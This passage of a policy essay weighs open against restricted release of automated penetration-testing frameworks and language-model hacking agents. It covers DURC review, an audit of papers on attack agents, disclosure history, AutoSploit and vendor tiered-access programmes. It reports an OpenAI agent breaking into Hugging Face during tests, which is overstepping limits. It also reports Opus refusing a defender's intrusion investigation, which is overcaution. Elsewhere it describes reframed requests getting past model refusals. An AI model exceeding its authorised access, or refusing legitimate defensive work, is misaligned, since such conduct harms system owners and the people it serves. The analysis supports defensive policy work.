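The usual safeguards inside an agent do little to stop deliberate misuse. Many agents ask a human to approve risky actions, which prevents accidents, but Happe and colleagues point out that a criminal can approve the attack. A developer can also contribute to harm and still be hard to blame for it. They imagine one who builds in good safeguards, only for a later model to get around them in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. They think this justifies discussing proportionate restrictions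 on access to such tools, at least until defenders are better prepared or reliable technical controls exist.

They take the idea of a review board from DURC. In their view, applying DURC to penetration testing suggests that some high-consequence capabilities need oversight similar to biosafety levels, the graded containment rules for laboratories. This could include institutional review boards with a mandate to judge, before publication, how far a new security model might proliferate. Their example is a research model that can sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, which they say researchers should test only in isolation and not publish openly.

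This proposal is narrower than reviewing every framework, and Happe and colleagues make it tentatively, leaving the board out of their formal recommendations. They ask conferences and journals to require a structured assessment of dual use, covering the balance between attackers and defenders, the safeguards, whether a release can be reversed and how easily others could deploy the tool. They also ask tool authors to publish a safety review that says what the agent will refuse to do and what its builders cannot guarantee. They recommend that research favour defence and that any attack components be kept behind access controls. They doubt that regulation alone would achieve much, because it is slow, does not bind criminals and can push work into other countries.

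Indeterminacy is also a problem for the board, because if nobody can predict what an agent will do with next year's model, the board can't either. It could test the agent with the best models available and retest it when better ones appear, but by then the code may already be public. If the board took the argument seriously, its first decision would have to allow for future improvements in models, so the board would partly be guessing.

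### The difference in cost

Happe and colleagues concede one large difference between the fields. A biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits abuse, while an off-the-shelf language model costs little to start using and little more to use again. They say this creates fundamentally different incentives, but do not say what it means for the analogy.

Automated exploitation frameworks can be easier to misuse than the H5N1 papers were, which in one respect strengthens the analogy with biosecurity. A reader who wanted to misuse those papers still needed a laboratory, a virus and people able to work with it, while someone who downloads a working agent needs only a computer and access to a model. The definition of dual use research of concern (DURC) covers results that people could directly misapply, and ready-to-run software meets that condition more easily than a written method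 does.

But the low cost that strengthens the case for a review also makes a review less likely to prevent harm. If an agent is cheap to run, another may be cheap to build, and a board that withholds one gains only the time somebody else needs to write a substitute. Biosecurity rules work through grants, laboratories and registered stocks of pathogens, and agents need none of these. A board's time would probably be best spent on frameworks that took rare skill or expensive training to build, which would be harder to replace. Withholding a simple agent that many programmers could reproduce would achieve little.

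Advocates of the DURC approach disagree about how expensive it is to misuse biology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite a 2007 National Research Council report that described the materials and equipment for a biological attack as inexpensive and widely available. They regard language models as a more severe case of the same problem, whereas Happe and colleagues contrast the two fields. If the council was right, expense is less of a barrier to misusing biology than Happe and colleagues suppose, and the fields are more alike.

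Happe and colleagues add that a tool need not be scientifically new to cause concern, because even a minor improvement matters if it makes attacks cheaper while defence stays expensive. Part of their evidence comes from cURL, a widely used networking tool whose maintainers stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026. The share of reports that described a real problem had fallen from a long-term rate of 15% to 5% in 2025, as people used language models to produce plausible but false ones. The reports later became much better, and the maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones. The episode shows how easily a language model can create work for defenders, but the reports were not attacks, and the later ones helped make cURL safer.

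### What authors report about misuse

A review board would add little if researchers already assessed the risks of their agents and acted on them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines what researchers write about doing so. Its current version covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in June 2026 and kept 35 of 215 candidates. To catch work that had appeared only as preprints, they also looked at 186 later papers citing two early studies and kept 19. Each paper had to present a working agent, driven by a language model, that carried out attacks in an experiment. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only generate exploits.

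They coded each paper on eleven points, derived from the 2026 conference rules and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. Four points concerned the ethics discussion: whether the paper had one, and whether its authors considered who would benefit, weighed harms against benefits, and recognised dual use. The others covered future models, protection of the experiment, ethics-board review, disclosure of new vulnerabilities, disclosure of ways around a model's safeguards, conditions of release, and advice for defenders. Happe did the main coding. Two language models then coded the papers separately, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

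Thirty-one papers, or 57%, acknowledged that people could misuse the work. Only eight, or 15%, reported a concrete mitigation, which Happe and Cito defined as disclosing a vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard, withholding or restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to language-model attackers. Counting general advice, such as ordinary security hardening, raises the share to about a third. Some protection for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network, was described in 91% of papers, but that protection does not apply when someone else runs the agent elsewhere.

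Researchers released their code for 21 papers (39%) and printed attack prompts without releasing all the code for another six (11%). They reported withholding the code or restricting access for security reasons in only four papers (7%), and did not mention whether the code was available in the remaining 23 (43%). Researchers who released code or prompts recognised dual use more often than the others (70% against 44%), so open release did not usually come from ignorance of the risk.

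Nine papers discussed the effect of future models, but only two acknowledged that better models would also make their agent easier to abuse. Nine papers described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the company that supplied the model. Happe and Cito trace this practice back to the two early studies they started from, one of which was their own.

The audit supports the claim that authors seldom document a decision about misuse, which a DURC review would require them to do. Only four papers explicitly weighed harm against benefit and explained the decision to go ahead. However, Happe and Cito stress that they measured reporting rather than conduct. Authors may have discussed the risks at length and left the discussion out of their papers, and some of the 23 teams who did not mention their code may have withheld it for safety. The true share of papers with a countermeasure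 could lie anywhere between 15% and 70%. The upper figure rests on the most generous assumptions, counting the silence of all 23 teams as a precaution and including general advice.

Some of the missing measures would not have applied. Only one paper reported a new vulnerability, and its authors disclosed it. The other agents mostly automated known attacks, so there was no software maker to warn. The audit also excluded frameworks trained by classical reinforcement learning, such as DeepExploit, so it provides no evidence of how their authors handle misuse. It did not measure whether anyone had used the released code to cause harm.

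### The 2026 conference rules

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so programme committees are the closest thing the field has to pre-publication review. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, but they varied widely in what they asked for, and two covered ethics in only a sentence or two.

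The strictest rules came from USENIX, the association that runs the USENIX Security Symposium. Every paper needed an ethics appendix of up to one page, and the organisers could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Authors had to identify everyone their research might affect, describe the harms they had and had not mitigated, and explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it. USENIX acknowledged in its guidelines that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical course. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also required an ethics section, although authors with nothing to discuss could write "None". Reviewers could refer a troubling paper to a research ethics committee, which could suggest rejection.

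Happe and Cito expect such rules to produce more written statements than safeguards, because authors can meet most of the requirements by describing who might be harmed and how. USENIX asked for mitigations but also accepted a list of unmitigated harms. Testing an agent on an isolated network without human participants does not normally require ethics board approval, and if the agent uses known exploits, there is no new vulnerability to disclose. A team could therefore comply fully and still release an unrestricted agent. Happe and Cito want the rules to include explicit questions about release conditions and help for defenders.

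This is a prediction, since most of the audited papers predate the rules, but researchers in the field have similar worries. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the security and privacy community, including current and former conference chairs, for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Several warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, with authors using language models to write their ethics sections. When USENIX first made ethics sections mandatory, for its 2025 symposium, more than 20% of papers failed in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. The organisers were willing to enforce the requirement, but a missing section is much easier to detect than a weak safeguard.

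The conferences have already changed their rules in opposite directions. For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and reviewers still consider ethics. It expects research that uses established approaches to need little analysis, and a new agent running old exploits could easily fit that description. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy now tells authors who develop new tools, including new modes of attack, to discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. This requirement is closer to a DURC assessment than its 2026 rules were.

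Conference policy also favours releasing code. In 2026 USENIX rejected papers it had already accepted if their authors had no satisfactory reason for not sharing their code and data. Preventing hostile use before defences are in place could count as a reason, so researchers could ask to withhold a dangerous framework. But they had to justify withholding it, whereas under a DURC-style review they would have to justify releasing it.

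A programme committee also has limited power over release, and like the biosecurity board with the H5N1 papers, it sees the work only after the researchers have finished. USENIX and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy let authors post a preprint while the committee is still deciding, and authors can publish the code themselves if the committee rejects their paper. A review meant to control release would have to start earlier and cover people who never submit to a conference.

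## The case for publishing them openly

Many security practitioners would object to a publication review even if it worked as intended. They hold that public attack tools make computers safer by pushing people to fix weaknesses and letting defenders practise against real methods. Publication also lets outsiders check what a tool can do. The argument predates automated frameworks and began in a dispute over whether to publish details of software flaws.

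### Full disclosure and its critics

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a software flaw told the maker privately. From 1988 they could report it to CERT, a clearinghouse that checked reports, alerted the makers and published the details once a fix was available, according to security writer Bruce Schneier's newsletter, Crypto-Gram (2001). Many makers did nothing. Some threatened the researchers with legal action, as Schneier recalls in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical" and released a patch only after somebody had written an exploit. Researchers then turned to full disclosure, publishing everything they knew about a flaw, and companies began to fix flaws routinely.

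Schneier's explanation for this is economic. A flaw mostly harms the software's users, so the maker has little reason to pay for a repair until bad publicity makes the flaw costly for the maker too. Secrecy doesn't keep attackers ignorant, because they find flaws for themselves. Schneier accepts coordinated disclosure but thinks it works only because of the threat of publication. A review board that could forbid publication could weaken that threat if its authority covered individual flaws.

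Scott Culp of Microsoft argued against open publication in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), after computer worms such as Code Red and Nimda caused billions of dollars of damage that year. Culp blamed the criminals who wrote the worms but also accused the security community of supplying the "blueprints". In a passage quoted in the University of Fribourg's history of the debate, he wrote that every one of these worms used a flaw for which step-by-step instructions had been widely published. This pattern suggests that the instructions helped, but it cannot show how many of the worms would have appeared without them.

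Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* tells supporters of full disclosure to admit that it helps unskilled attackers break into "grandma's computer", but argues that without it many companies would hide flaws and avoid the cost of patching. In a September 2000 essay kept by Packet Storm, Schneier had already noted a different weakness. Early that year, thieves had stolen credit card details through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Publicity had led Microsoft to patch the flaw a year and a half before, but the owners of the servers had not installed the patch.

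Tools raise a further difficulty because they can be dangerous without revealing any new flaw. In the mailing-list post *Re: Recent Attacks* (2000), Marcus Ranum defended people who build tools in good faith and condemned those who write software designed only to cause harm. Few developers of exploitation frameworks would fail a test based on purpose, since nearly all of them say they are helping defenders. Happe and colleagues instead suggest withholding a tool if it would make malicious use easier by much more than it would help defence. They recognise that this contradicts the tradition of full disclosure.

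### What defenders gain

Metasploit's maintainers have defended publication most explicitly when releasing exploits for dangerous flaws. In 2017 contributors rebuilt EternalBlue, the exploit behind the WannaCry ransomware attack, so that security teams could test whether it would work against their own machines. Rapid7's *Metasploit: The Power of the Community and EternalBlue* (2017) argues that defenders need the same tools as attackers to understand what they face. The contributors left out the ransomware and the ability to spread from machine to machine. Since criminals already had the exploit, the release mainly helped people who had not been able to get it.

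BlueKeep is a flaw in the Windows service for controlling a computer remotely. Microsoft patched it in May 2019, and by early June a researcher had built a Metasploit module for it (Paganini, *Expert developed a MetaSploit module for the BlueKeep flaw*, 2019). Metasploit published its own module, based on that researcher's code, in September, when just over a million machines on the internet were still vulnerable. Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) argues that "democratic access to attacker capabilities" matters most to defenders who rely on open-source tools. Metasploit's maintainers also wanted volunteers around the world to test the module and make it more reliable, which would help intruders as well as security teams.

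Rapid7 had seen fewer attacks on the Windows service than it expected, but it took that measurement before anyone could have used the published module, so the low figure does not measure the effect of publishing. Other evidence suggests that people quickly use leaked attack code. Newman, in *Of Course Everyone's Already Using the Leaked NSA Exploits* (2016), reported signs that outsiders were trying out hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency about a week after an anonymous group leaked them. Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* also warns that criminals and governments repurpose tools and techniques that professional testers have developed.

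Public tools are also teaching material. Two earlier studies discussed by Happe and colleagues conclude that competent defenders have to learn how attacks work, and recommend supervision, codes of conduct and certification for students. A course can impose those conditions on its students, but not on everyone else who downloads the tools. Given the shortage of trained people, the best reason for publishing automated frameworks is probably that they could bring penetration tests to organisations that cannot afford a human tester.

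Restrictions can keep defenders from using a tool when they need it most. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face tried to investigate the intrusion with Anthropic's Opus, but the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company switched to a model whose weights anyone can download. Happe and colleagues use the case to show the harm strict access rules can do. The case involves a language model rather than an exploitation framework, but whoever controls access to a framework could also turn away an investigator they can't distinguish from an intruder.

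Publication also lets other people check a researcher's claims. In 2024 a research team reported that an agent using GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of 15 vulnerabilities when given a public description of each, and 7% without the descriptions. The team withheld the agent's code, its instructions and the model's outputs. *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* disputed the interpretation, pointing out that the agent could search the web. Without the outputs, readers could not tell how much the model had worked out and how much it had found online. Models have since become far better at hacking, so the claim in that title is outdated, but the complaint about evidence still holds. A review board would need such details as much as other researchers do, but it could read them in confidence, so the need for checking does not by itself require open publication.

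### The AutoSploit dispute

At the end of January 2018, a pseudonymous "cyber security enthusiast" called Vector released AutoSploit, which linked Metasploit to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. When a user entered a type of software, AutoSploit collected the addresses of machines that appeared to run it, then launched Metasploit modules against them in sequence. It used no machine learning. It chose modules by matching their names to the search term, unless the user told it to try them all. Vector said in BlackBerry's *AutoSploit Developer Improves Metasploit Penetration Testing* (2018) that AutoSploit had taken "a good couple of days" to build.

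Critics feared that publishing exploitation frameworks openly would empower script kiddies, people who run attack tools written by others without understanding them. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on Schneier's website, contrasts script kiddies with the L0pht hackers, who told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Breaking into computers took skill then, and script kiddies were an early sign that tools could replace that skill. The essay argues that AI is now widening the gap between what people understand and what they can do, and that any solution will involve using AI for defence.

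Critics objected mainly to AutoSploit's connection with Shodan. Richard Bejtlich, a longtime security expert, said it "puts it over the edge" and saw no legitimate reason to make mass attacks on public systems so easy, as Motherboard reported in *New Tool Automatically Finds and Hacks Vulnerable Internet-Connected Devices*. In Help Net Security's *AutoSploit* (2018), the researcher Craig Williams said the tool was much closer to malware because it seemed designed to attack computers without permission. Vector partly conceded the point to BlackBerry, advising professional testers to supply their own list of machines because Shodan's results could come from anywhere in the world.

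Vector replied to Motherboard that the same criticism would apply to anyone who releases open-source offensive tools. Others said there was nothing new to worry about. *Threat or menace?* (2018), an Ars Technica article, found just over 400 lines of code that did what people could already do in an hour or two by copying scripts together. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, had given talks on a very similar combination almost ten years earlier. Metasploit and Shodan had each caused the same alarm when they were new, and Bejtlich had predicted in 2009 that Shodan would disappear, but both had since become ordinary professional tools.

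Rob Graham, who ran the company Errata Security, went further and called the release good for security. Graham expected script kiddies to break into weak systems and do little damage, after which the owners would fix them, leaving fewer openings for serious criminals and foreign governments. This works only if owners notice the break-in, and the owner of a hijacked camera that still works has little reason to repair it. Amit Serper, another researcher, said that attackers were using exploits Serper had disclosed to run enormous botnets, networks of hijacked devices whose owners often don't know anything is wrong.

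David Harley of the security company ESET gave the most balanced view, telling SecurityWeek that AutoSploit's basic functions were already available but that the tool reduced the knowledge needed to use them. He expected more amateurs to attack organisations that were slow to patch. SecurityWeek noted that Metasploit was gaining exploits faster than many companies could install patches. Chris Morales of Vectra Networks, whom it also interviewed, predicted a rash of attacks on internet-connected devices.

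No public report seems to connect AutoSploit with a named attack, although a victim who finds traces of a Metasploit module may be unable to tell what launched it. People certainly downloaded and copied the tool. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to its code to May 2023. The index's *Automated Mass Exploiter* entry later showed 5,170 stars, which users give to projects that interest them, and 1,130 forks, which are copies of the code. These figures measure interest rather than attacks. AutoSploit was also crude, so the apparent lack of attacks involving it is weak evidence about frameworks that choose modules well.

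Bejtlich and Williams objected mainly to AutoSploit's automatic search for victims, a feature that many later frameworks lack. DeepExploit and AutoPentest-DRL choose attacks against a server or network that the operator specifies, as in an authorised test. A reviewer could reasonably treat automatic searches for strangers' computers as a warning sign. The feature would be easy to check for, although Vector's couple of days of work suggests that an attacker could easily add it to a published framework.

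### The Wassenaar controls

Governments have already tried to regulate this kind of software by its function. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. A 2013 amendment added "intrusion software" to restrict exports of offensive tools, but Happe and colleagues report that the controls also hindered routine defensive work, such as telling a colleague abroad about a flaw or running an international bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws.

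Researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large software companies protested the controls between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to implement them as originally written, and the arrangement's members narrowed them to allow benign security work. Happe and colleagues conclude that future export controls should explicitly exempt research, define the controlled items narrowly and be drafted with security specialists.

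The episode is good evidence against broad definitions. Defenders break into computers too, so a rule that covers software for breaking in also covers many of their tools. The DURC criteria that Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted for language models have a similar fault. A board required to examine every tool capable of running an exploit would spend most of its time on ordinary security work.

But the episode is much weaker evidence against a narrow rule. The objections concerned exchanges between defenders, and a review limited to public releases of unusually capable frameworks could leave those alone. Export controls also differ from a publication review because they depend on where software is going rather than on what its release would add. The protests narrowed the controls but didn't abolish them, so they don't establish that security research is incompatible with regulation. They do suggest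 that drafting a narrow rule is hard, even for governments trying to catch only offensive tools.

### When publication favours defence

Three weeks after AutoSploit appeared, OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) urged AI researchers to learn from computer security, for example by reporting flaws in AI systems confidentially. It also suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether computer security's disclosure practices suit AI, and asked whether publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people trying to prevent the misuse.

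How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or sharing it with each other, and on whether they can use it. A paper whose results take expert knowledge and expensive equipment to apply helps few of them, while a finished tool may contain everything they need. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a middle range of ability, who can apply the result but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code extends it to people with very little skill, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "script kiddie" case.

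Defenders may also have the knowledge already, or be unable to use it. If they can use it, the benefit depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. A solution that one company can impose centrally will spread faster than one that requires millions of people to act.

Most of these points favour publishing new software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers can often find the flaw without help, so secrecy protects less. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that a computer security researcher published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to replace lock systems in buildings worldwide, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Knowledge of how to make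 a virus can also favour attackers if no vaccine is possible, which is one reason biologists tend to be more cautious about publishing than security researchers.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers had borrowed the security field's conclusions without checking that the same conditions held. In the 2019 debate over releasing text-generating models, several researchers argued that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare. But AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can hardly stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, more often than it does for software flaws. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which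 might still justify publishing.

### Frameworks and machines that nobody has patched

The main reason for Shevlane and Dafoe's warning does not apply to a framework that selects existing modules. Although the framework is AI research, the weaknesses it exploits are mostly in software, and most of these flaws already have an effective fix. Publishing it therefore gives software makers almost nothing new to repair, so the threat of publication that makes coordinated disclosure work has little purpose here. Any pressure from the release falls on the owners of unpatched machines.

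The comparison with a new flaw fails for those owners. Shevlane and Dafoe assume that updates spread easily, but about a million machines remained vulnerable to BlueKeep four months after the patch. More patches are also arriving. Happe and colleagues report that March and April 2026 had the highest numbers of published vulnerabilities since the international register began in 1999. A framework can help an overworked security team decide which machines to repair first. But the worst-protected owners are probably the least likely to know about it or have time to run it, and attackers can search for those owners specifically.

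Skilled attackers gain little from a published framework, since they can use Metasploit directly. Publication matters most for attackers who could run a framework but could not choose exploits well on their own, at the low end of the "Goldilocks zone". Small organisations without a penetration tester are in much the same position, so publication helps them too. Whether it helps attackers or these organisations more depends partly on how much a framework adds to its user's ability, which has to be measured.

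Shevlane and Dafoe would reject one popular argument for release, that a single tool adds little to what others have published or soon will. They recommend asking what the field as a whole should do, because if every researcher reasoned this way, everything would be published. This is a fair answer to some of AutoSploit's defenders, but it has more force for frameworks that do not yet exist than for those already public. Metasploit has been public since 2003 and no new rule could take it back, so a reviewer has to count it as something attackers already have.

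Shevlane and Dafoe also advise judging a line of research by the methods likely to follow from it, rather than by the weaknesses of one system. DeepExploit and AutoPentest-DRL are likely to lead to better ways of choosing among known exploits, which system owners can defend against by installing patches. The case for open publication is strongest for these frameworks. It is weaker for language-model agents that write their own exploits, because a later model could use the same published code against flaws that nobody has patched yet.

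## The case for limited access and staged release

An author can publish some parts of a framework and hold back others. Under tiered access, users get different levels of access according to who they are and what they need, and only people who pass a check get the sensitive parts. Under staged release, the author publishes everything in steps and uses the time between them to prepare defences or watch for misuse. Biologists already use tiered access for some dangerous data, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI applied both methods to AI models that are good at hacking.

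### Tiered access in biosecurity

When the biosecurity board wanted to keep the H5N1 methods out of the journals in 2011, nobody had a system for passing them to the scientists who needed them. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, in a project led from Microsoft, later set up such a system for their research on AI protein design. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order against known toxins and pathogens. The team showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some of this software no longer detected them. They privately warned the software's makers and helped them improve it. *Science* published the work in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code.

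The team sorted that material into levels by how much harm it could do, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, controls access to it. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they want the files for. Specialists review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they may use the files.

Biosecurity specialists have proposed similar checks for AI tools that design proteins or genomes. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving many more people capabilities that only state programmes used to have. Vetting suits biology fairly well, because most people with a serious use for the data work at an institution that can vouch for them. It suits security testing less well, since AutoSploit's author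 was a pseudonymous enthusiast and volunteers help to write Metasploit's modules.

### What an author can release separately

A reviewer could treat each part of a framework differently. The most restrictive way to let people use a framework is a hosted service with logging, in which the author runs the program, users send it tasks over the internet, and the author records what they do.

| What the author releases | What reviewers gain | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
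|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | An account of the method, which they can criticise but not rerun | Warning of the kind of attack to expect | Ideas, useful mainly to people who could build the tool anyway |
| Aggregate results | Success rates to compare with other work, but no way to check them | A sense of how urgent their repairs are | Little beyond the knowledge that the method works |
| Code | The means to rerun the experiment and find errors | A tool for testing their own networks | The same tool, with safeguards they can remove |
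| Trained weights | The exact policy that produced the results | A tool that works without new training | The same saving, which nobody can take back |
| Hosted service with logging | Trials of the finished tool, but no view of its workings | Tests that need little skill and no installation | Supervised use that the operator can cut off |

Code is the part of a publication that matters most to attackers. Happe and colleagues report that somebody used an open-source agent to hack Thailand's finance ministry in 2026. They also point out that open code lets a hostile user find the safeguards and remove them. Distributing only the compiled program, the form a computer runs, used to make that harder, but language models can now turn compiled programs back into readable code.

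Withholding trained weights matters less for most frameworks than for large language models. The developer of a tool like DeepExploit could publish the code without the weights, so users would have to repeat the training. That would stop casual users but probably not a patient programmer with some practice machines. Most language-model agents have no weights of their own, only written instructions, which are even easier to replace. The weights of a large language model are much harder to reproduce, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that they come with "no undo button" once they are public. The centre wants developers to open a model only as far as they can demonstrate that doing so is safe.

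The main alternative to releasing a framework's files is to host it as a service. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this structured access, and Happe and colleagues recommend it, with customer identity checks, for models that have offensive abilities. Amazon began selling an autonomous penetration-testing service in March 2026, so hosting can work commercially. A university group could hardly run a similar service, because someone has to check customers, read the logs and answer complaints for as long as it operates.

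Most language-model agents already depend on a model that another company runs. If that model refuses to attack a computer, the agent can't do much, even if its code is public. Restrictions on models can therefore prevent some of the misuse that a review of frameworks would aim to prevent. They don't affect DeepExploit, which needs no language model, and an agent's user can avoid them by switching to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Until recently such models were too weak for autonomous attacks, but Happe and colleagues cite new research in which small ones performed competitively.

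The company still has to decide which requests to refuse. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models refused a request and then carried out the same request when it was introduced differently. They propose judging a request by its technical content instead of its stated purpose, weighing how much the answer would advance an attack and how much harm could follow against its value to defenders. They accept that an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Defenders and attackers also often need the same answer, and the content of the request then can't show which of them is asking. Companies have responded by checking the person as well.

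### Staged release before 2026

OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so in February it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse it and how to detect its output. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Others can cut such a delay short, as two computer scientists did in August when they published their own copy of the full model.

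The method relied on using the small model to detect problems with the large one early. An author can't easily do the same with a language-model agent, because if the first stage is an agent running on a weak model, any user can connect a stronger one the same day.

### Who could use the restricted hacking models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and Anthropic said the model had discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others use the model to prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). *Anthropic is expanding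 its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Glasswing started with about 50 organisations and that newcomers had to meet security criteria. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

OpenAI started a smaller programme in February. By April it was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. In August the company reorganised its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* states that the aim was to equip trusted defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a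 less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model for the Red tier, answered 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing.

Anthropic followed in October with three tiers of its own. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most security work, and that vetted users get versions with fewer blocks. Both companies were still taking applications at the start of December 2026, on these terms:

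| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, normally up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and offensive tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, normally up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
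| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying individually | Code review, malware analysis, responding to break-ins |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Advanced authorised tests and vulnerability research |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the checks on applicants. An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A company that wants Red Team Access must attest to background checks and tight control of its accounts and devices, and prove that it does red-team work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two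 weeks, but high demand has caused delays. It reviews Specialized Access together with the US government. Members of every tier normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and none may use the models for extortion or mass destruction of data.

OpenAI also varies access by model. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they get the same treatment as any other customer from the newer GPT-6.2 models unless their organisation also has Red approval. Its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval even within Daybreak Red. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI added identity requirements and closer monitoring for that model, and trained it to stay within systems it has permission to test. The training included a simulation of the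 Hugging Face break-in, which vetting customers would not have prevented because it began in OpenAI's own tests.

### Removing dangerous material before an open release

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, can't vet the people who download its models, so it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less dangerous. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the company's most capable open-weight model. The removal lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

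Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model that still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. The score probably still rose because hacking draws on general programming skill, which the company wanted to increase. Removing training material has the advantage of being harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Users can strip refusals out of an open-weight model without adding any knowledge, but to reverse the removal they would have to supply the missing material and train the model on it. Further training can be cheap, though, and Moonshot can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers.

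Open-weight models also limit how long anyone else's restrictions can last. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that these models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute described the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A company that withholds a hacking model can expect the delay to last months, or less if a competitor doesn't also withhold its model. Happe and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, with abilities comparable to those of Mythos Preview, in the same month that Anthropic announced its restrictions.

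### What a waiting period could achieve

Coordinated disclosure delays publication for a limited time so that the software's maker can write a patch. The DNA-screening team could use a delay in much the same way, because a small number of companies made the screening software and could improve it.

A framework that launches old exploits attacks flaws that already have patches, so a warning to the owners of unpatched computers could only repeat the notice that came with those patches. Some owners would install them during a delay of, say, six months. But new flaws and new Metasploit modules appear throughout the year, so the framework would have a fresh supply of unpatched machines to attack when the delay ended. The author would have no better reason to publish then than at the start.

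A short delay could still have modest uses. Intrusion-detection companies could study the framework's behaviour and learn to recognise it. Hospitals or utilities could run it on their own networks before outsiders do. Each use needs a named recipient and a deadline. If the author can't name anyone who will use the time, a delay mostly postpones both the benefits and the harm.

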